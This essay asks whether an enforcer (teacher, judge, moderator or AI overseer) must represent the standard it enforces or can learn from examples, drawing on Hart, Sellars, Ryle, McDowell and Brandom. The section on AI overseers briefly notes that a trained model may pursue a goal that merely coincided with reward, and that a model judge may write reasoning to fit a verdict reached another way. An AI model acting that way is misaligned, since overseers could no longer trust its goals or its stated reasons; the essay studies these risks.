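# Whether a rule enforcer must represent the standard it enforces, or can generalise from examples

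## What it means to enforce a standard and to represent one

Teachers, judges, referees and content moderators all measure other people's conduct against a standard and act on what falls short. Some AI models do the same with the output of other models, scoring or blocking it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each asked what such an enforcer needs to judge cases it has never met. One answer is the standard itself, in a form the enforcer can apply, and another is a good supply of examples. Anyone who sets up an enforcer has to decide whether to write a policy, collect cases, or do both.

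### Two fathers

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined two fathers taking their sons to church. One tells his son beforehand that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son to look, because this is the right way to behave. Hart used the example to explain how law reaches the public, comparing the first father to legislation and the second to precedent.

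The boy who watched has to guess whether it matters which hand removes the hat or how briskly, whether the hat must go under the seat, and whether it may go back on during the service. Hart thought the boy would manage by using common sense and his knowledge of what adults find important. The boy who heard the rule has a description that he can apply by himself at the next church.

If each boy is now put in charge of the door, both will probably stop a man wearing a cap. When a woman walks in wearing a hat, the boy who heard the sentence lets her pass, because it covers only men and boys. The other boy couldn't tell from the demonstration whether his father bared his head as a man or simply as a churchgoer. If a man comes in with his hood up, the boy with the rule has difficulty too, because he has to decide whether a hood is a hat.

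Hart illustrates that difficulty with a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars and buses, but the people who wrote it never thought about a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that the wording marks out only the plain cases, and that whoever must decide another case has to ask whether it resembles them closely enough in the respects that matter, much as a judge does with a precedent. The contrast between the fathers is therefore weaker than it looks, but Hart thought some of it remained, because the words of a rule still place tighter limits than an example does on which features deserve attention.

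Young children can start enforcing a rule after a single demonstration, without hearing the rule stated. *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds watched one person do something arbitrary with an unfamiliar object, then protested when another person did something different with it. This does not show that they would have judged correctly if the second person's action had been only slightly different.

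### Enforcing and complying

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) defines normative behaviour by compliance, enforcement and commentary. A person can easily comply with a rule without being able to enforce it. A pupil who wears the same grey jumper every day complies with the school dress code without knowing its limits, because he needs only one acceptable outfit. The teacher who enforces the code must judge whatever several hundred pupils wear, including garments that no shop sold when the school wrote it.

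Enforcing a standard also takes an attitude, not just regular behaviour. In *Sovereign and Subject*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Hart compared a group that habitually goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose rule is that men bare their heads in church. Both groups might behave equally regularly, but only people who have a rule treat a departure from it as a fault, regard the fault as a good reason for criticism, and accept such criticism when they receive it. Chess players move the queen in the same way and also have views about how anyone ought to move it. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a work on child development, makes the related point that someone who follows a convention may only want to avoid sanctions, whereas an observer who enforces it with nothing at stake shows some concern for the group's way of doing things.

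An enforcer must also be able to get things wrong. Hart illustrated this with the official scorer of a game. The scorer's rulings are final and determine the result, but he still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can fail in it. If there were no rule apart from his choices, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", and no ruling could be right or wrong. Enforcement in the sense used here is like the ordinary game, because something other than the enforcer's verdict determines which conduct is correct.

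The standard an enforcer applies may differ from the written rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a road where the stated limit is 65 miles per hour, but the unstated pattern of sanctions supports driving at 75. A newcomer who learned only from the road sign would enforce a different standard from one who learned only by watching whom the police stop, and each would have grounds to call the other mistaken.

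Enforcers also have to give reasons for their verdicts, which people who only comply with a rule seldom have to do. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) write in *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people and machines judge rule violations, that a decision in a well-run legal system comes with reasons showing that it agrees with the rules that govern it. A platform that removes a post should likewise be able to point to what was in the post and to the clause of its code that forbids it. Reasons also make revision possible, because an appeal needs something to contest.

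### Three meanings of "represent"

Whether an enforcer must represent its standard depends heavily on what "represent" means. The most helpful distinction here comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). A rule fits behaviour if it describes it truly, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammar books, one modelled on Latin and the other modern. Both sets of rules pick out the same infinite set of correct sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both sets therefore fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the half who were taught it. For Quine, a rule guides people's behaviour only if they know the rule and can state it. By that strict test, no grammar guides native speakers of English, although both books fit what they say.

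Quine was criticising Noam Chomsky, whose followers held that native speakers follow particular rules without being able to state them. Quine found this middle position obscure. If two grammars agree on every sentence, a speaker's judgements of sentences cannot show which grammar is in the speaker's mind. One grammar might divide a string ABC into AB and C, the other into A and BC. Asking the speaker which division is real would not help, because the linguist cannot yet explain what the question means. Quine allowed that other dispositions might settle it, such as which transformations of a sentence speakers will accept. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky met the challenge, but disputes it and looks to the philosopher Michael Devitt for a third position.

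Three senses of "represent" emerge from this exchange. One is explicit representation, a statement of the standard that the enforcer can consult, quote and revise. This is close to Quine's guidance, except that the statement may be written down rather than remembered. The enforcer does not have to rehearse it each time. Hart pointed out that an adult chess player who moves without thinking of the rules still observes them, because the player would cite them if challenged, whereas a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square is not observing the rules.

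An enforcer internally represents a standard when a state inside it carries the standard's content and causes its verdicts, whether or not it can put the standard into words. This is Chomsky's middle position, applied to standards of conduct. An enforcer merely conforms to a standard when its verdicts match the standard but nothing inside it corresponds to the standard, as falling stones conform to the law of falling bodies. Mere conformity counts as representation only on the most generous reading, which treats matching a standard as representing it.

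People seem to rely on standards that they cannot state. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, separate explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. Members of a culture largely agree on who is standing too close, and will show their displeasure, but cannot give a consistent rule. The theory models the mind on large language models. On this theory, a new explicit norm has to come to mind to influence behaviour, much as a language model responds to text in its input. An implicit norm is built into the trained connections that produce the response. With enough repetition an explicit norm can become implicit, and a person may then follow it by reflex. This account of mental architecture is still a proposal, but it locates the middle sense of representing a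 standard in those trained connections.

Heyes objects that researchers who define norms as rules assume the kind of mental representation they set out to discover. An influential model in her field, by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, gives each person a mental "data base of normative rules". Clear examples of rules are things people say or write down, she points out, and it is uncertain what a rule in the head would be if it is not a sentence. Defining norms as standards avoids the assumption about mental representation but leaves open whether a person has to represent the standard or only conform to it.

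### A school dress code

Suppose a school's only rule about clothes in lessons is that pupils may not wear outdoor clothing. In the first week, teachers send a parka and a hooded raincoat back to the cloakroom but allow a blazer and a cardigan. In January, a pupil arrives in a wearable blanket, a thick fleece garment with sleeves and a hood, made for watching television on a sofa. Nobody at the school had heard of wearable blankets when the rule was written.

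The wording of the rule allows the blanket, which is clearly indoor clothing, but the blanket looks much more like the parka than the blazer. A teacher who considers the rule's purpose could decide either way. The blanket is harmless if the school wants to keep wet coats off the chairs, but objectionable if it wants pupils to look ready for work.

Suppose that the words do state the standard, and that three people take turns enforcing it at the classroom door. The head of year has the rule pinned to the wall. The supply teacher has never read it, but she judges by a feel for what people put on to go outside, which she picked up from watching colleagues. If asked for a reason, she can only say that a garment looks wrong. The caretaker stops anything with a hood. All three judge the parka, the raincoat, the blazer and the cardigan correctly. When the hooded blanket arrives, the head of year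 and the supply teacher let it through, but the caretaker sends it back.

Representing the standard could mean having a statement of it or having an internal state with the right content. The supply teacher shows that an enforcer can do without a statement. She does have the internal state, so she supports the requirement in its second sense, and only the caretaker fails to meet it. The opposite claim, that examples are enough, also has two meanings. It may mean that the supply teacher never needed the handbook, which many people who insist on a grasp of the standard would readily accept. Or it may mean that an enforcer could go on judging new garments correctly with nothing inside it that corresponds to the rule. A fair part of the dispute is therefore about words. The rest is about how long people like the caretaker can stay lucky, and what evidence, beyond a record of past verdicts, would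 distinguish them from the supply teacher.

### Where an AI overseer gets its standard

An overseer is an enforcer whose subject is an AI system. Developers can give an overseer its standard in several ways, only some of which involve stating the standard to it.

The oldest method is to train a classifier on labelled cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a set of moderation models, describes how this is traditionally done. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups. The policy itself is never part of the training data, so the classifier has to infer it from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones. If the policy changes, the classifier has to be retrained. For the school, this method would mean training on thousands of photographs marked "allowed"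 or "not allowed", without the handbook.

A reward model learns to give a score instead of a yes or no. In the common version, people pick the better of two outputs, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between them predicts those choices. The usual formula gives the probability that people prefer output A to output B as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give an even split, and a two-point lead gives A about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Nobody has to say what makes an output good. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, note that people can evaluate things they could never demonstrate, and that researchers used such evaluations to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

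Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new outputs without a person looking at each. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* as turning individual human judgements into a reusable evaluator, though its scores remain proxies for what people wanted. A second gap can arise when developers use those scores to train another model. Tallinn and Ngo warn that the model under training may acquire a goal that only coincided with high reward during training, much as hoods coincided with outdoor clothing in the first week of term.

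A policy-reading judge gets the text each time it judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can revise the policy without retraining the model, so the school would only have to edit a sentence. Training still involved examples. To build the internal tool behind these models, OpenAI rewarded a model for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks, so practice on cases helped teach it how to apply a text. OpenAI also combines the two methods in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and the policy-reading model then reviews it.

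Developers can also train the model on the document. OpenAI does this with its main reasoning models, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. The models learn OpenAI's safety policies directly and reason about them when they respond. An overseer trained this way would not need to be given the document with each case, because it would already have learned the text.

Of these overseers, only the judge that reads a policy is certain to have an explicit representation of the standard available, and even it may not work from that representation. Hart allowed that some judges might decide by hunch and then pick a rule to fit, and a model could likewise write reasoning to fit a verdict it reached some other way. A classifier or reward model trained on cases has no statement of the standard to consult. It may resemble either the supply teacher or the caretaker, and its past verdicts alone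 are not enough to tell which.

There are three views on what an enforcer needs. Some hold that it must grasp the rule, because otherwise nothing would make its verdict on a new case correct and it could not give a reason for it. Others regard enforcement as a practical skill that is built through training and that no list of rules can fully capture. Others think that an enforcer given enough well-chosen examples will judge new cases correctly, even if nobody gives it the rule.

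## The view that an enforcer must grasp the rule

People who think an enforcer must grasp the rule start from cases like a parent answering "went" when a small child says "goed". The parent is treating the child's word as a mistake. They argue that to treat something as a mistake, a person needs some idea of what would have been right, though the child needs no such idea to say "went" next time.

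The fullest version of this argument depends on a distinction between kinds of rule that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew in *Language as thought and as communication* (1969). Sellars was writing about how people learn and use language, but parents who correct a child's speech are also enforcers, because they judge it against a standard and act when it falls short.

### Rules of action and rules of criticism

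A rule of action states what someone ought to do. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi, 2009) gives the example that anyone who has made a promise ought to keep it. People follow such a rule by doing what it requires because it requires it, so they have to understand it. A rule of criticism states how something ought to be, for example that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, or that people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. These rules apply even though a clock cannot act and nobody can feel sympathy simply by deciding to. A clock that strikes at seven minutes past has gone wrong, whereas a piece of chalk cannot fall to the floor incorrectly.

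If clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, somebody has to build them well and keep them wound. A school's ban on outdoor clothing likewise combines a rule of criticism, about what clothes in lessons ought to be like, with a rule of action for teachers, which is to send a pupil in a parka back to the cloakroom. A five-year-old whose father puts her in a cardigan every morning satisfies the rule of criticism without having heard of any rule.

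Sellars needed rules of criticism to account for language learning. As Akagi notes, if children had to understand a language's rules before they could conform to them, they would already need a language in which to understand those rules.

### Behaviour that training selects

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, used the term "pattern-governed behaviour" to explain how something can conform to a rule of criticism without understanding it. Such behaviour shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to produce the pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it, and nobody has to intend the pattern. Sellars compared it to the dances of bees, which natural selection shaped. Akagi excludes a falling stone because, although it moves in a regular way, nothing selected its acceleration. The clock qualifies because its designer, maker and keeper together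 selected the timing of its chimes.

A child learning to say "This is red" is in much the same position as the clock. Her parents encourage the words when she is looking at something red and discourage them when she isn't. After a while she says them at the sight of a tomato without deciding to. Sellars thought that what speakers avoid saying matters even more than what they say. Competent speakers do not say "It is raining and it is not raining", and he regarded the rules behind such habits as constraints rather than incentives.

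Sellars also counted as pattern-governed behaviour what Ludwig Wittgenstein called knowing how to go on, such as continuing a number series beyond what the teacher wrote down. On this account, a child with no concept of the rule can still apply "red" correctly to things she has never seen, which concedes a lot to people who think examples are enough. Because handling new cases doesn't require a grasp of the rule, Sellars's argument that trainers must have one rests on what they are doing when they correct someone.

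### What trainers have to know

Natural selection shaped the bees' dances without anybody having the dances in mind, but trainers select behaviour on purpose. Sellars construed them as reasoning from a rule of criticism to a rule of action. They start from the thought that trainees ought to behave in a certain way, and conclude that they themselves ought to do whatever is likely to bring that behaviour about. A child learning to talk only has to end up behaving as the rule of criticism requires. Her parents act on the rule of action, which they reach by thinking about how she ought to talk.

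This reasoning also explains how a rule can affect someone who has never thought of it. The rule helps explain why the child says "This is red", but only because her parents had it in mind while teaching her. Sellars wrote that trainees conform to rules about how things ought to be because trainers obey the corresponding rules about what to do.

Sellars applied the claim to later trainers as well as to whoever first taught a language. His example of a trainer who "knows the rules" is a child's parents, who inherit their language from a long line of earlier speakers. His trainers think about how the child's words function and try to make her use of them fit. A more cautious version would require only the person who set the pattern to know the rules, and would let later trainers pass the pattern on by frowning at whatever sounded odd to them.

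It is less clear whether he showed that trainers must have such thoughts. He was describing how training goes, and a parent who frowned at "goed" and smiled at "went" out of pure habit would reinforce and extinguish the same tendencies. Defenders of the view can reply that this parent trains the child without correcting her, just as a hot stove trains children to keep their hands away without correcting them. The reply is fair if "correcting" means treating something as a mistake, but it leaves open whether a habit of frowning would produce equally good speakers.

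The trainer's knowledge does not have to be in words. Few parents could state the conditions under which a thing counts as red. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, describes speakers as espousing these standards implicitly. Robert Brandom, a philosopher in the same tradition, quotes an early remark of Sellars's that "A rule is lived, not described." The argument from correction therefore supports the claim that an enforcer needs an internal representation, but gives little support to the stronger claim that an enforcer needs a statement of the rule.

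Even an expert's judgements remain partly pattern-governed. Sellars observed that people can decide to look in the next room but cannot decide to judge that there is a burglar in it. He thought the same of inference, and imagined two men who both get from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Jones draws the conclusion directly. Smith reasons that anyone entitled to the first statement is entitled to the second, and then makes the second. Only Jones is inferring, because Smith is working out what he is allowed to say. A head of year who notices a parka is like Jones, since she sees it as a coat without consulting the handbook. She shows her grasp of the rule when she then sends the pupil to the cloakroom because coats do not belong in lessons.

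### Telling a mistake from an oddity

An enforcer who knew only what usually happens would wrongly object to the wearable blanket, which was highly unusual but allowed by the wording of the dress code. The same enforcer would also miss violations that had become common. If the heating failed and most of the class started wearing parkas, parkas would be normal but still against the rule. Language raises the same problem on a larger scale. A child almost never hears "It is raining and it is not raining", but she also never hears countless sentences of good English, so she cannot tell from frequency alone which of the missing sentences are wrong.

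This is a good argument against the view that an enforcer could learn a standard just by watching what people do, but it is much weaker against training on labelled cases. If someone has marked the blanket "allowed" and the parka "not allowed", the labels already separate what is correct from what is common. Whoever wrote the labels had to know the difference, but that person may not be the enforcer. So far, the argument shows only that someone in the system must represent the standard.

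A stronger argument for the view is that enforcers need to grasp the rule to recognise their own mistakes. Sellars's child eventually learns to criticise other speakers and then herself. A teacher with that ability can look again at a garment she stopped a pupil for wearing and conclude that she was wrong. To do so, she must distinguish how the garment struck her from whether it was outdoor clothing, which requires an internal representation of the standard, though not a written one. The supply teacher could change her mind about a garment if she realised that nobody would wear it outside. The caretaker cannot catch his mistake, because if he looked again he would only see the hood again. A school could still employ him, provided pupils could appeal to someone who understood the rule.

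### Notice and reasons

Another argument starts from what enforcers owe to the people they judge. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of King Rex, who sets out to reform his kingdom's law and fails in eight ways. Unable to draft a code, Rex begins by deciding disputes one at a time, hoping that general rules will emerge from his rulings. After hundreds of cases, neither he nor his subjects can find any pattern in them. Later he writes a code but keeps it secret while deciding cases by it, and his subjects resent that too. Fuller concluded that a legal system needs general rules, that it must make them public, and that officials must act in line with the rules they have announced.

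People who are trying to comply need an enforcer who grasps the rule. A pupil can follow a dress code only if she can find out what it requires before she leaves home. If a teacher sends her back to change, she can fairly ask what was wrong with her jacket and what would have been acceptable. The answer "It looked like the others we stopped" would not help her much in choosing what to wear the next morning or in appealing the decision.

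Of the arguments for the view, this one comes closest to requiring a statement that people can read, but the pupils need to read it, not the enforcer. Rex had an explicit representation of his standard while his code was secret, and he gave nobody notice. Examples can also give some notice. Hart's boy who only watched his father knew roughly what to do at church, and lawyers advise their clients from decided cases. Fuller accepted that many people keep the law by copying others who know it better. A school that published photographs of permitted and forbidden clothes would give its pupils a fair amount of notice, though not about a garment that resembled both sets.

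The duty to give reasons demands more of the enforcer, because the reason given ought to be what actually led to the verdict. Suppose the caretaker sends back the hooded blanket, and the school office writes to the parents quoting the ban on outdoor clothing. The office has misstated why he stopped their child. Sellars held, as O'Shea explains, that to credit people with knowledge is to place them in a "space of reasons", where they can justify what they say. By that measure, the caretaker does not know that a parka breaks the rule, even though he is right to stop it.

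Some institutions do not require enforcers to show that they have grasped the rule. In an English jury trial, the judge explains the law to the jurors, but they convict or acquit without giving reasons, and the court does not ask how they applied it. A defendant's protection comes partly from the published law and the right to appeal, and only partly from the jurors' understanding.

### Changing the standard

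Schools also change their rules. If this one decides in February to allow scarves, the head of year can add "except scarves" to the handbook, and every teacher who works from it can allow them from the next morning. If the enforcer was trained on cases, someone has to relabel every example of a forbidden scarf and retrain it, and its verdicts on shawls may change too. Sellars thought the ability to revise a practice comes with full mastery of it. On his account, learners who have come to understand how their language works can formulate new standards and use them to reshape the language.

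This argument favours an explicit representation, since a rule must be stated before anyone can edit it, but it doesn't show that each enforcer needs a copy. The supply teacher could hear about scarves in the staff room and adjust at once, because she knows what scarves and exceptions are. The caretaker might go on stopping hoods whatever the handbook said. Editing the statement in one place changes enforcement only when the enforcers' verdicts depend on it, as developers intend for AI judges that read a policy with each case. The advantage is practical and would matter little for a standard that never changed.

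### An enforcer that someone else designed

A speed camera looks like a counterexample to this view. It identifies cars that exceed the limit, and their drivers are fined, although the camera has no concept of a speed limit. It seems to be enough that the engineers who set it up have that concept. Sellars's distinction even supports the counterexample, because a clock can strike correctly without understanding anything, thanks to people who understand what it is for.

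Defenders could answer that the police enforce the limit and the camera is only their tool, like a referee's whistle. This reply saves the view but leaves it with almost no content, because any device could then do the judging, however it worked, as long as someone who understood the rule was using it.

A speed camera relies on its designers' understanding of the rule. The engineers knew that speed was what mattered and built the camera to measure it, so it correctly judges even car models that did not exist when they installed it. Their understanding does not help when a case depends on something they left out. In Britain, an ambulance on an emergency call may exceed the limit, but a camera that measures only speed will flag it anyway, and somebody then has to look at the photograph and cancel the fine. Such cases need an enforcer that grasps the rule, or one that passes them on to someone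 who does.

The difficulty is greater when people train an enforcer instead of building it, because a trainer chooses the verdicts but not the features the enforcer uses to reach them. The caretaker's colleagues may have understood the dress code perfectly and still taught him to look for hoods. An engineer decides what a speed camera measures, so the engineer's knowledge of the rule is good evidence about how the camera works. A labeller's knowledge of the rule is good evidence about the labels used to train an AI classifier, but much weaker evidence about what the classifier learned from them.

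Sellars considered "anthropoid robots of the future", which Akagi describes as sensing their surroundings by radar and printing marks on a memory tape. A mark might correspond to lightning and change how the robot behaves. Sellars called this correspondence picturing and treated it as a plain matter of fact. Whether the mark also means lightning depends on its role in the robot's system, including what prompts it, what the robot infers from it and what the robot does as a result. Similarly, a classroom door with a camera might contain a state that corresponds to coats and keeps the door shut. To have the concept of outdoor clothing in Sellars's sense, the door would also have to make inferences, for instance that a garment nobody would wear in the street is not outdoor clothing.

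According to O'Shea, Sellars required observers to have at least an implicit knowledge of their own reliability, whereas Brandom allows someone else to vouch for them. If Brandom is right, a school could rely on a door that understood nothing if the head of year had good grounds for trusting it. She would need to know what the door responds to, or to have tested it on hooded indoor clothes and coats without hoods, because knowing the dress code would not give her those grounds.

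## The view that enforcement is a practical skill

Philosophers who regard enforcement as a practical skill start from a regress of rules. A teacher with a written dress code still has to decide whether a particular garment is outdoor clothing. If she needed another rule to decide that, she would need a further rule to apply the new one, and she would never reach a verdict. These philosophers conclude that every enforcer relies at some point on a trained ability to judge cases, and that written rules only partly describe that ability.

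### Three versions of the regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a comic dialogue about one step in Euclid's geometry. Achilles has two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It follows that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion, and challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept the conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept a third statement, that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has him write this down, and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth statement, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later he has written a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

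The Tortoise disputes nothing in the notebook but fails to draw a conclusion from it. Adding another line cannot help, because the Tortoise would have to draw a conclusion from that line too.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, made a similar argument about intelligent action in general. He argued that people can act intelligently without first considering a proposition about what to do, which his opponents thought necessary. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, can think of the wrong maxim, or of the right one a move too late. If thinking well always required an earlier piece of good thinking, no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle also argued that people can accept a maxim without acting on it. As an example, he said he often persuaded himself to smoke less while filling and lighting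 his pipe.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's version, in section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), is about what a rule means. If a rule required nothing until somebody interpreted it, any action could be interpreted as obeying the rule and also as breaking it, so talk of obeying or breaking it would make no sense. A second interpretation, meant to explain the first, would itself need interpreting. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call following the rule, or going against it, in actual cases.

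The three arguments concern different difficulties. The Tortoise understands all the statements but infers nothing from them. Ryle's bad chess player may infer well enough but doesn't know which maxim applies to the position. Wittgenstein's problem arises even for someone who does both perfectly. A machine that never failed to draw a conclusion from its premises would still need something to settle what "outdoor clothing" covers.

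### The regress at the classroom door

Suppose a pupil arrives in a padded gilet, and a new teacher finds only a rule that pupils may not wear outdoor clothing. She asks whether a gilet counts, so the school defines outdoor clothing as anything its makers designed to be worn outside. She now has to find out what the gilet's makers intended, and the school tells her to go by the label. The label lists both the garden and the sofa as places to wear it. The school could add that anything suitable for both indoors and outdoors counts as outdoor clothing, but then she would have to forbid a cardigan whose label mentions country walks.

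Each addition helps, and the rule about labels would settle many garments that the original wording left open. Legislators write definitions for the same reason. But somebody still has to apply the words in every definition and notice when it gives a silly result. If the teacher needed a further rule for every word she applied, she could not have applied the first definition or stopped a parka, but she stops the parka without looking anything up.

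An AI judge that reads a policy with each case is in the same position. Its developers can make the policy longer, but the model must already be able to apply its words to a case, and that ability comes from training.

### What a skilled enforcer has learned

Ryle thought that knowing a rule was itself knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Similarly, a teacher could learn the school handbook by heart and still be bad at enforcing its rules.

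Ryle thought that skilled people do follow standards. Someone who knows how to behave at a funeral or persuade a jury acts on principles, and it is possible, at least in theory, to explain why they succeed. But they follow the principles in the way they act, without also having to remind themselves of them. Ryle compared rules to spectacles, which people look through and not at. Someone who keeps appealing to principles probably does not know what to do, just as someone who keeps inspecting his spectacles is probably having trouble seeing. Written rules are useful for teaching beginners, but experts can write them only because people already had the skill.

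Ryle distinguished drill, which can teach a circus seal a complicated trick, from training, which teaches a recruit to read a map. The trained recruit learns what mistakes are and how to correct them, so he can judge his own performance. By that test, the supply teacher has a skill because she can catch her own mistakes, while the caretaker who stops anything with a hood has only a habit, even though he acts without consulting a rule. People who think an enforcer must grasp the rule make almost the same demand. Ryle disagreed with them mainly about whether the teacher must know a set of truths to meet it.

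Ryle also separated knowing how to behave from knowing how to give advice about behaviour. An adviser must also be able to abstract, express and impress. If a school wants its teachers to explain their decisions to parents, practice in judging clothes may not prepare them to do so. Defenders of the practical-skill view who accept this distinction concede part of the argument that enforcers owe people reasons.

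### Judgement without a code

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) applied similar ideas to moral judgement. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell explored the idea that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge (course notes *Virtue and reason*, 2022). He denied that anyone could codify it. However carefully people drafted a code, there would be cases where a kind person could see that applying it mechanically would be wrong. McDowell wrote that people grasp right conduct "from the inside out", through the notion of a virtuous person (quoted in Jacobs, 2023).

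Suppose a platform tells its moderators to remove cruel jokes. A moderator removes a joke about a politician's stammer but leaves up a comedian's joke about his own. To be consistent, she writes down an exception for people who joke about themselves. Then a bully sets up an account in his victim's name and uses it to post jokes about the victim. The moderator can see at once that these are cruel, although her exception allows them. She could amend the exception, but she would be changing it to fit a judgement she had already made.

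McDowell argued that judgements can be consistent without following from a principle, and he regarded many people's reluctance to accept this as a prejudice. He used Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to keep adding two, a case where there is a formula. People are confident that the pupil will write 1,002 after 1,000. McDowell thought they were right to be, but he argued that their confidence rests on ways of responding that the pupil shares with everyone else, not on a formula working like a machine inside the pupil's head. If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, then depending on them does not make kindness less rational.

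The view also changes how we understand a disagreement in which the arguments have run out and one person can perhaps say only "You just don't see it." *Virtue and reason III* (2019), from the same course, explains that if principles settled every case, people who disagree in this way would just not have been clever enough to work out the answer. McDowell thought that some cases are hard in a deeper way, and that a person may be right about one without having an argument that would convince everybody.

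A pupil who has lost an appeal would have good reason to dislike this answer, because a prejudiced teacher could give it as easily as a perceptive one, and someone who lacks the sensitivity has no independent way to tell them apart. McDowell's argument is persuasive about kindness and cruelty, but it is weaker for a speed limit, which needs only a number and a few exceptions. A standard that nobody can codify may also still have an internal representation. People recognise faces that they could not describe well enough for a stranger to pick out, so they must hold the information internally in some form.

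### Norms that begin in practice

Robert Brandom gave the skill view its most ambitious form in *Making It Explicit* (1994). As Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, explains, Brandom wanted to avoid two mistakes. One is to think that every norm is an explicit rule, which leads to the regress. The other is to think that a norm is just a regularity in what people do, which leaves no difference between what they do and what they ought to do. (Any stretch of past behaviour also fits many different rules.)

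Brandom argues instead that norms exist first in how people treat one another's performances. Someone knows how to ride a bicycle or apply a concept if she can tell, in practice, correct ways of doing it from incorrect ones. She shows this in what she does and in how she responds to what others do. Words such as "ought" and "permitted" come later, and allow people to state what they were already doing, then argue about it and improve it.

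Sellars's trainers had to think about how a learner ought to behave, but Brandom's account begins with enforcers who have no language or concepts. They still treat some moves as wrong, for instance by beating the offender with sticks. Brandom did not think that a sanction has to be physical. A group might bar an offender from its weekly festival, which changes what he is entitled to do.

A school could acquire its dress code in this way. For years the code is unwritten, but teachers frown at coats and pupils take them off. Then a new head teacher writes "No outdoor clothing" in the handbook. If the staff have always allowed scarves, they can tell her that she has misdescribed their rule. Her wording has to match what the staff already enforce before anyone can use it to correct how they enforce it.

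On this account, one teacher can be wrong because her colleagues judge her judgements, but it is harder to see how the whole staff could be wrong. If whatever they agree to stop is thereby forbidden, they are playing the game that Hart called "scorer's discretion". Brandom answers that judging is itself something people can do correctly or incorrectly, so a norm is never simply the sum of their verdicts. In his phrase, it is norms all the way down, though his critics doubt that this explains anything.

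### People as pattern completers

Leibo and colleagues suggest a psychological mechanism that could underlie such a skill. On their theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person takes in a situation and recalls relevant memories, and a network trained by past experience then predicts what comes next, one step at a time, until it arrives at an action. In effect, the person answers the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?"

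Their example is a woman called Alice, who is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on a table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden, which works like an explicit norm, would have a similar effect but come to mind in many more situations than Bob's request. If the table instead holds an apple and a plate, Alice does not need to remember that plates are inedible, because the trained network would hardly ever continue the scene with her eating one. Her attitude to the plate works like an implicit norm.

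The theory explains how the regress can stop. Leibo and colleagues think that practice can turn even logical reasoning into a habit. Someone who accepts that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining, concludes that the ground is wet without consulting a rule of logic. The Tortoise accepts all the premises but lacks the habit of drawing the conclusion from them.

They define a norm by its enforcement. Behaviour is normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval or disapproval supports it. On this account, sanctions work mainly by informing people. When someone complains to a friend about the prime minister's conduct, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister will never hear the complaint and so isn't punished by it.

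Leibo and colleagues also expect implicit norms to prevail when they conflict with explicit ones, and to change through repetition more than through argument. If they are right, a practised enforcer may be slow to adopt a new rule. A supply teacher who had spent years stopping pupils from wearing scarves might understand that the school now allows them but still stop the next pupil out of habit.

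Leibo and colleagues rely on other people's studies and report no new experiment. They cite Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding", in which people stand by a moral verdict although they cannot justify it. In a 2007 study by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, a demanding mental task removed people's rationalisations but left their moral judgements in place. Leibo and colleagues also cite research on the Hadza, whose expert bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in their bows' design. Most of the bow makers studied defended their choices by saying, for example, that this was the Hadza way.

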